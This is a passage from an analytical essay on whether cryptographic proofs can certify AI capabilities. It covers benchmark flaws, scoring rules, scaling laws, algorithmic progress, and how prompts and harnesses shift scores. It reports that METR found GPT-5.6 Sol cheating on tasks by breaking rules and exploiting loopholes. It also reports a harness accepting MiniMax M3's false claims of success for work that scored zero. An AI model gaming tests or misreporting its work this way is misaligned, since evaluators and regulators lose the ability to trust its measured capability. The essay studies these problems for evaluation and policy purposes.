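Testing is much weaker when the claim concerns every possible input. A regulator may want to know that a model never gives working instructions for an attack, which is a stronger demand than a low average. Consider a program that takes 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. One version is perfect, while another fails on a single unbroken run of 2,001 inputs at an unknown place. A tester who tries 137 million inputs has only about a one-in-four chance of hitting that run. Wu and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove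 that no method can reliably tell such programs apart from their answers without asking an enormous number of questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Their theorem covers simple programs built from yes-or-no operations. They expect something similar for neural networks but haven't proved it.

### Faulty tasks and familiar ones

Even when everyone agrees on the kind of task, individual tasks can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of programming ability made from real changes to public software. The model receives a description of a problem and edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after trying to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark.

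OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdraws the company's support for the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the task description never mentions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of the full set, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%.

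OpenAI also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that some of the tasks or their solutions appeared in models' training data. Contamination can raise a score without a matching gain in ability, while a test that rejects correct work lowers it. Both can affect the same benchmark, and readers can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger. A proof would certify the result of the faulty test as written, without correcting for either effect.

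Proofs could help a little with contamination. If a developer has committed to its training data, an auditor could ask for a proof that none of the benchmark's tasks appear there word for word, though the proof wouldn't rule out paraphrased copies. Tasks written after the developer has committed to the model avoid the problem altogether. Proofs could also reduce the computation needed to correct a faulty benchmark. If the developer had committed to the model's answers, a new circuit could grade those answers with the corrected tests, without running the model again.

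OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the tasks were a random sample, chance would account for only about 5 points either way, far too little to explain the rise. But the two figures aren't enough to determine how much of the rise came from better programming and how much from familiarity with public tasks or flaws in the tests. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too, using an automated process that checks the models' attempts and failures for signs of faulty tasks.

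Benchmarks outside programming contain errors too. In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Questions about attack planning or laboratory technique often lack the definite answers that let other experts check mathematics problems, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in them.

An agreement that names a benchmark would therefore need a way to replace it. It would also need a rule for old certificates, since each refers to the tasks and tests in use when the developer generated the proof.

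### Three scores from the same attempts

The scoring rule can matter more than the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it estimates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

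In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that policy, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted these attempts as successes, it was over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

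METR also tried leaving out the cheating attempts, which gave an estimate of 71 hours. R&D World reports that this also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. A developer could produce a valid proof of any of the three figures, using the attempts and METR's judgements about cheating as inputs. An inspector who received only the proof of 11.3 hours would not know that another reasonable rule gave a result more than 20 times higher.

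None of the three rules is clearly the right one for a dangerous capability. When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If the model had never cheated, some of those attempts would have succeeded and others failed, so its horizon would probably have fallen between the lowest and highest figures. But someone worried about cyberattacks may want to count cheating as a success if the model got past the test's restrictions by finding a weakness in the software.

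Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, and METR notes that its result depends heavily on how it detects cheating attempts. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before answering. A certified total would leave out this reasoning.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters as well. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $T$ is

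$$p(T)=\frac{1}{1+(T/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $H_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p(T)$ to 0.8 and solving for $T$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$H_{80}=H_{50}\times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta=1$ and a sixteenth if $\beta=0.5$. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. Its 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes if $\beta=1$ and 10 minutes if $\beta=0.5$. Both values of $\beta$ are illustrations, but they show that two certificates about one model could differ greatly because one used a stricter standard of success.

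The success rate that matters depends on the threat. A company that lets a model run its payroll needs it to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker who can recognize a success and try again may be satisfied with one attempt in ten. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also uncertain, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so it could not have shown whether the model exceeded a legal limit of four hours.

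### Grades from people and laboratories

Wu and colleagues define a task as a distribution of questions and a "judge", which turns a question and the model's answer into a result. Under this definition, METR changed the task for GPT-5.6 Sol when it kept the questions and answers but changed the judge.

A circuit can include a grading program, but not a laboratory experiment or a person's judgment of whether a plan would fool a bank's fraud department. A proof can use those results if the grader signs them, as in the work of Chiesa and colleagues, but this doesn't settle whose grades to use. If two biologists grade the same 100 protocols and one accepts 40 while the other accepts 25, the developer could prove a score of either 40% or 25%.

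If an AI model did the grading inside the circuit, someone would still have to test a sample of the protocols in a laboratory to find out how often the grader is right.

Laboratory tests are also slow, so they tend to be small. With 50 independent experiments, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 19 points either way at 95% confidence. Trials that compare people working with and without a model's help are even less precise, because both groups add uncertainty to the difference. A written test about laboratory methods is much easier to run at scale, and its scores are much easier to prove. If regulators insisted on cryptographic proof, they would probably get more tests that a computer can mark and fewer that resemble the activity they are worried about.

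### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Researchers in psychology and education say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A related property, predictive validity, is how well the score predicts performance elsewhere. An arithmetic test written in difficult English may have poor construct validity, because a child who is good at arithmetic can fail it by misunderstanding the questions.

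AI benchmarks have had both problems for years. Wu and colleagues recall that large models soon got top scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two early collections of language tests, often without becoming correspondingly more reliable. Dynabench, a project in which people kept writing new test cases, repeatedly found that models that scored well on established benchmarks did worse on new or unusual examples.

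*Beyond Static Leaderboards* examines predictive validity for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. It combines 14 studies based on one industrial benchmark and compares them with seven earlier agent benchmarks. No single benchmark covers more than four or five of the dimensions that matter when a company uses an agent, and the paper argues that an overall score leaves out too much to evaluate an agent properly. Most of this evidence concerns industrial equipment, and misuse may be harder to predict. A company can at least check a benchmark against its own experience, while evaluators hope never to see a real attack succeed.

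A good reply is that single benchmarks may be unreliable but many of them together are not. Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at programming and science questions too. If scores across many benchmarks are strongly correlated, one number can summarize most of the differences between models, in the same way that a student's average mark smooths out one badly written exam. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a number. A simple index of this kind assumes that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

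$$s_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's general ability, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $a_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit a large table of scores. Models need not all have taken the same tests, so researchers can replace old benchmarks while keeping a single scale.

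An index that combines many benchmarks is better than a single test. A few faulty tasks have little effect on the total, and a developer would have to manipulate many benchmarks to change it much. The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, so a circuit could compute the index $C_m$ from scores that the developer has already proved. Such an index is probably the best thing to certify for a claim about a model's general level.

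It is much less useful for setting a limit on a particular dangerous skill. Suppose that scores on a test of attack planning have a correlation of 0.9 with the index, which is very strong, and that they vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. The spread that remains after using the index to predict the score is

$$10\times\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 4.4\ \text{points}$$

If these remaining differences follow a normal distribution, about one model in forty will score at least 8.5 points above its prediction. This estimate applies only to models from the same population as those used to calculate the correlation. A developer could train a small model mainly on biology, giving it unusually strong biology skills despite a modest index, and the correlation among general-purpose chatbots would be of little use in predicting this.

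The correlation could also weaken once a law depended on the index. At present, developers generally want high scores on everything. If crossing a threshold value of $C_m$ brought extra restrictions, a developer would have a reason to hold down its scores on the index's benchmarks while still improving the skills its customers pay for. An index can also contain a mistake that all its benchmarks share. If they all counted cheating as failure, averaging them would not show how a model like GPT-5.6 Sol might have scored without cheating.

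## Can capability be predicted from training compute, which a proof could check?

Unlike a benchmark score, training compute can be measured without choosing tasks or a scoring rule, and a developer can't lower it on the day of a test. A proof that includes a running total of operations could show that a training run stayed below a limit. If training compute closely predicted a model's abilities, such a proof would also put an upper limit on them, which a test score cannot do.

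The reasoning needs a function $f$, increasing in the training compute $c$, such that no model trained with $c$ operations has a capability above $f(c)$. A proof that $c \le c_{\max}$ would then give

$$C(M,T,B)\ \le\ f(c)\ \le\ f(c_{\max})$$

The second inequality follows from the proof, but the first is a claim about how training works, and evidence for it has to come from experiments on other models.

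### From compute to loss

Researchers can predict one result of training, the model's loss, very well. The loss on a text is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the word piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

A scaling law is a formula for the loss that researchers fit to small training runs and then extend to larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, in which the loss depends on the number of parameters $n$ and the number of word pieces $d$ in the training text:

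$$L(n,d)=L_0+\frac{a}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{d^{\beta}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the other constants come from the fit. Training takes about $6nd$ operations, so for a fixed amount of compute a larger model sees less text. The best compromise is to let $n$ grow in proportion to $c^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which gives

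$$L_{\text{best}}-L_0\ \propto\ c^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15. Using ten times the compute would shrink the gap between the loss and $L_0$ by about 29%, and halving the gap would take about 100 times the compute.

Even so, compute alone doesn't determine the loss. The two most influential studies of scaling disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and text, and early developers who followed the first one trained their models on too little text. The loss also depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each weight update. Lourie and colleagues couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each scale of small model, but they got an accurate one with 256. A curve fitted to badly tuned models understates what a given amount of compute can achieve, so it can't serve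 as an upper limit on capability, and a legal limit based on it would be too lenient.

A predictable loss does not make performance on a particular task predictable, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one word piece in 10,000 belongs to the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model's typical probability for the right answer on those pieces rises from 10% to 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its overall loss has fallen by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on the loss curve.

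### Sudden jumps and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named this gap between loss and ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2·10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP, so even the compute at which the jump happened differed between model families.

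Another of their examples shows how a failure can mislead. The largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5·10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model without the suggested changes to the architecture, and it beat chance at 2.5·10²⁴ FLOP.

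Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer consists of ten word pieces and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each piece right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$:

| Accuracy on each word piece | Accuracy on the whole answer |
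|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column appears as a sudden jump in the right column. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition improved smoothly with size. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either exact match or all-or-nothing marks for multiple choice. They acknowledge that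 errors on different word pieces aren't independent, but the simple formula reproduces the pattern.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six tasks, the loss on the right answers improved while the scores stayed flat. But they argued that a lack of partial credit couldn't be the whole explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice results by the probability it gave each option, and the jumps disappeared there too.

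The two papers concern models from 2020 to 2022, and their thresholds are now only of historical interest. Their arithmetic still explains why a smooth improvement can look sudden, and it gives evaluators a good reason to record partial progress. But for many kinds of harm the strict rule is the right one, since attack software with nine correct steps out of ten may not run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make the same point about practical and policy decisions, where the outcome people care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

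A smooth measure also has to be forecast very precisely to be useful. If a task takes 100 steps that must all be right, and a forecaster expects the model to get 95% of steps right, the predicted success rate on the whole task is 0.6%. If the model gets 99% of steps right, its success rate is 37%, so the four-point error makes the predicted success rate about sixty times too low. The smooth measure also needs a reference answer to compare with, which is easy to supply for arithmetic but not for a fraud or an attack plan that could succeed in many ways.

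### Thresholds in the loss

Later work measured training progress by loss instead of compute. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

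On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which differed in language and format, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. They included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of the correct option. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense. So the scoring rule explains many of the early examples of emergence, but not all.

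A regulator could ask for a proof of the loss, since a circuit can compute it like any other score. But the threshold of 2.2 applies to one body of text, one architecture and one way of splitting words into pieces. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares how well models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answer questions about conversations. Which collection looked better at a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

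Snell and colleagues tried to forecast where a threshold would lie. They took models that still scored at chance on a benchmark and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of training data for that benchmark. Fine-tuning moved the threshold, so that weaker models began to succeed, and more data moved it further. For each amount of data $D$ they described the score with

$$\text{score}=A\cdot\max\big(E(D)-L,\ 0\big)+B$$

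where $L$ is the model's loss before fine-tuning, $B$ is the score from guessing, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They fitted a curve to $E(D)$ and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gave a forecast of the loss at which a model would start to succeed without any fine-tuning.

Their main forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold on all four benchmarks they tried. Depending on the benchmark, they could predict the threshold using about 2 to 4 times less compute than a model needs to reach it. That is impressive for models that show no sign of the ability when prompted, but it gives little warning, because each full generation of GPT models before GPT-5 used around 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The method also needs a benchmark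 and training data for the ability in question, so it cannot be used to predict an ability that nobody thought to test.

### Irregular trends and random seeds

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On a common-sense test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and then fell in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

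The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks under current methods, and better methods might raise it. In one study, a test appeared to show no trend because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Still, a regulator would need to establish that a trend exists for the particular dangerous skill before relying on it.

Chance also makes prediction harder, because training starts from random weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that hadn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. Someone who trained only one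 model at each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

To test larger language models with less compute, the researchers randomized the last layers of existing models and trained them further. When 10% of the new training text came from MMLU, 80 copies of a model with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One group never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it scored near zero. The other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format reliably. Randomizing part of a finished model isn't the same as training from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much two full-size training runs would differ.

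In the addition experiment, some models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most seeds succeeded. A compute limit based on the first jump in a single series of models could therefore be too high. A proof that includes the seed would establish which training run took place, but nobody knows how to tell from a seed whether the run will succeed.

### Where predictions work

Abilities can still be predicted in some cases. Snell and colleagues note that once a benchmark score has started to rise smoothly, researchers can forecast later models' scores very accurately. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which task accuracy follows simple power laws in training compute under controlled conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews another method, which predicts a model's loss on one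 dataset from its loss on another and has worked for models with up to about 20 times the training compute.

Cryptographic proofs could help by certifying some of the conditions that make forecasts reliable. A developer might train ten small models and one large one, and prove that all of them used the same dataset and training procedure. If scores on a skill rise smoothly across the small models, the regulator would then have reasonable grounds for forecasting the large model's score. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues supports this use. They fit scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and test them at 268 million, though they warn that small errors grow when researchers extend such curves.

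*Prescriptive Scaling* comes closest to estimating the function $f$ that an upper limit would need. For each amount of compute, it estimates a boundary near the top of the scores that different models reach after further training, rather than an average score. A few models will still score above this boundary, and a developer trying to build a dangerous model is more likely than most to produce one of them. The boundary can also move as training methods improve.

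### How the link drifts

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. Yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including programming. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance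 by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

This is a serious problem for the training proofs proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which cover pre-training but not yet reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's illustration, the certified training compute would fall by 90% with no loss of ability. Extending the proofs to post-training would make the total complete but wouldn't restore its old relationship to the model's abilities. The total also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) documents as affecting its scores.

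Epoch AI regarded GPT-5 as an exception and expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5. But the amount of compute needed for a fixed level of ability has been falling for years. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, an ability that now takes $c_0$ operations will take

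$$c(t)=\frac{c_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. Estimates of $g$ vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its writer's personal view, collects several, including two by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, produced one of the highest in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

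| Estimate | Yearly factor $g$ | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), alternative method | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Epoch AI essay, writer's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall expectation for the next year | 20 | 2 to 200 |

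In MIRI's calculation, the uncertainty comes from having only a few models at each level of performance. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI found the models that reached it with less and less compute and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach that level falls each year. The median factor over all levels was 16 and a weighted average was about 57, but one level gave 2.1 and the level just below it gave almost 30,000.

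In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, and that it partly measured how quickly others caught up with a few inefficient models. Removing two of these models lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. The same critic still forecast that the compute needed for one high level of performance would fall about thirteenfold in the following year. Even the low estimates imply that a compute limit goes out of date quickly. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 3·10²⁴ in a year if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3, and less than 2·10²³ if it falls by a factor of 60.

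Some of the apparent progress comes from not counting all the compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. A proof of the small model's training run could be correct and still leave out most of the computation behind its abilities. The developer could also commit to the larger model and prove that the training text came from it, but someone would have to decide how much of the larger model's compute to count.

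Other evidence supports compute limits. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago report that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Some also reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scales. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute to match an older design trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less to match one trained with 3·10¹⁶ FLOP. If most advances work like this, small training runs benefit less than the yearly factors suggest, and a compute limit stays useful for longer. However, these experiments were tiny by current standards, and better data may help small models as much as large ones.

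### Setting a limit with a margin

A regulator can allow for progress by setting the limit below the compute of the first model known to have a dangerous skill. If that model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit has to hold for a year, MIRI's central expectation of a factor of 20 gives a limit of 5·10²³. The cautious end of its range, a factor of 200, gives 5·10²². GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic, took about 3·10²³ FLOP in 2020 and would exceed the cautious limit. A factor of 2 would allow a limit of 5·10²⁴, but faster progress might make that out of date within months.

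High training compute is also weak evidence that a model is dangerous. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. Most models above a cautious compute limit would be harmless, and finding the dangerous ones would require testing.

A proved compute figure works well for comparing models. If a company proves that its new model used the same data and methods as its last one and only twice the compute, a regulator has some reason to expect a modest improvement on skills that have been rising smoothly. The regulator has much less reason for confidence if the new model used a hundred times the compute or a new kind of post-training. A very small training run is also reassuring, provided that it started from random weights and did not use a larger model's outputs as training data. The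 developer can prove the first condition by committing to the initial weights, but the second depends on where the training text came from, which the compute total does not record.

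## How much do prompts, tools and extra computation change what a model can do?

A proof of training compute covers only the computation that produced the finished weights. People can run those weights with different prompts, tools and amounts of computation. The model's capability is the best result that any affordable combination achieves. If the best combination is only slightly better than a plain prompt, a certified test score is close to an upper limit on capability. Researchers can measure the difference by keeping the weights fixed and changing one factor at a time.

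### The wording of the prompt

The smallest change an evaluator can make to a prompt is to its layout, such as labelling its parts "QUESTION -" and "ANSWER -" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". A person would treat the two as the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details like these and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. Larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions were still sensitive. How well a layout worked with one model also did not reliably predict how well it worked with others, so an evaluator could not find the best layout once and reuse it.

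*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews other measurements from the same period. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best. In an experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording the instructions changed which models scored highest.

These models are now old, and newer ones seem steadier. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it in an unexpected way. *Brittlebench* (2026) provides evidence that the problem remains. In its tests, typing errors in the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the MMLU exam questions by roughly 2%, and differences between prompts could reorder a leaderboard. But 2% is far smaller than 76 points, so for a current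 model on an ordinary benchmark, wording alone probably matters mainly when a score is close to a legal limit.

An evaluator who reports the best of many prompts can overestimate a model, just as a developer can get a misleadingly low score by trying many random seeds. If 12 prompts are equally good and the model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the highest of 12 independent scores will average about 58 instead of 50. The evaluator should therefore retest the best-scoring prompt on new tasks.

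### Worked examples and written-out steps

A prompt can also include a few solved problems before the new one, to show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that adding phrases such as "let's think step by step" markedly improved performance on various reasoning tasks.

The phrase helps because a model does a limited amount of computation in each forward pass. If it is asked for 38 × 47 with no working, it must work out the first digit of the answer in a single pass. If it first writes that 38 × 40 is 1,520 and 38 × 7 is 266, it only has to add two numbers it has already written. The weights are the same in both cases. So any score measured before evaluators knew about the phrase could understate what the model could do, even though a proof of that score would have been valid.

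Developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the phrase presumably adds little today. It's hard to predict from a prompt's meaning whether it will help, so evaluators have to try prompts to find out what they do. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* also cites experiments in which models kept performing well after researchers replaced the instructions with nonsense.

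### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold, or harness, can let a model search the web, run code, keep files and check its own work. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests how well models analyse biological data that records where in a tissue each measurement was made. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and 61.7% in the Latch harness. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet, a cheaper Anthropic model, by less than the 13.6 points it gained from switching to Latch.

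Other tests show much smaller gains. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) compares Anthropic's Fable model with and without an added harness on part of SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark. The harness raised the score from 81.1% to 82.4%. On 53 other tasks, which graders marked against a list of requirements, Fable scored higher with the harness on 17 tasks and lower on four. After the benchmark's usual correction for long answers, Fable scored higher with the harness on 20 tasks and lower on 33.

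Models can also improve a harness automatically. In *The Trinity* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4 out of 100 on a collection of games with a basic harness. After four rounds of automatic improvement to the harness, with the weights unchanged, the model scored 53.6. The second score uses the best-scoring compatible harness for each case and written skills from five practice trials, so it would be unfair to compare models with it. These advantages matter less when the score is used as evidence of capability, because an attacker can also practise and keep whatever works.

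As with layouts, a harness that helps one model may not help another. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents write harnesses, and three other models then use them on five tasks. The ranking of the harnesses depended on which model ran inside them. GPT-6.1 Sol's harness blocked a model from finishing if it had changed files without running a check, but didn't verify that the check had passed. In three of the five runs with MiniMax M3, the harness accepted the model's claim of success for work that scored zero. Each harness had only 15 results, so one extra success adds almost 7 points and the exact ranking means little. But a developer who proves a new model's score in last year's best harness may be using one that suits the new model badly.

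### One model, two harnesses

The largest well-documented gap for a recent model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the model never learns the rules or the goal in advance and has to work them out by playing. The score rewards a model for using few actions. If a typical person needs $a_{\text{human}}$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a_{\text{model}}$, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the score for that level as

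$$\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{model}}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published the model's results with two harnesses. After each move, the Standard harness sends the model the new state of the game and a record of earlier states and the model's visible replies. It deletes the private reasoning behind each move, though the model can preserve an idea by writing it in a reply. It also drops the oldest turns once the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and to replace old turns with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

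ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
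| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Adapter. The Adapter's worst result was 34 points better than the Standard harness's best, and it cost less. When runs with both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

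OpenAI had noticed the same problem with its previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction. Without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it uses one set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

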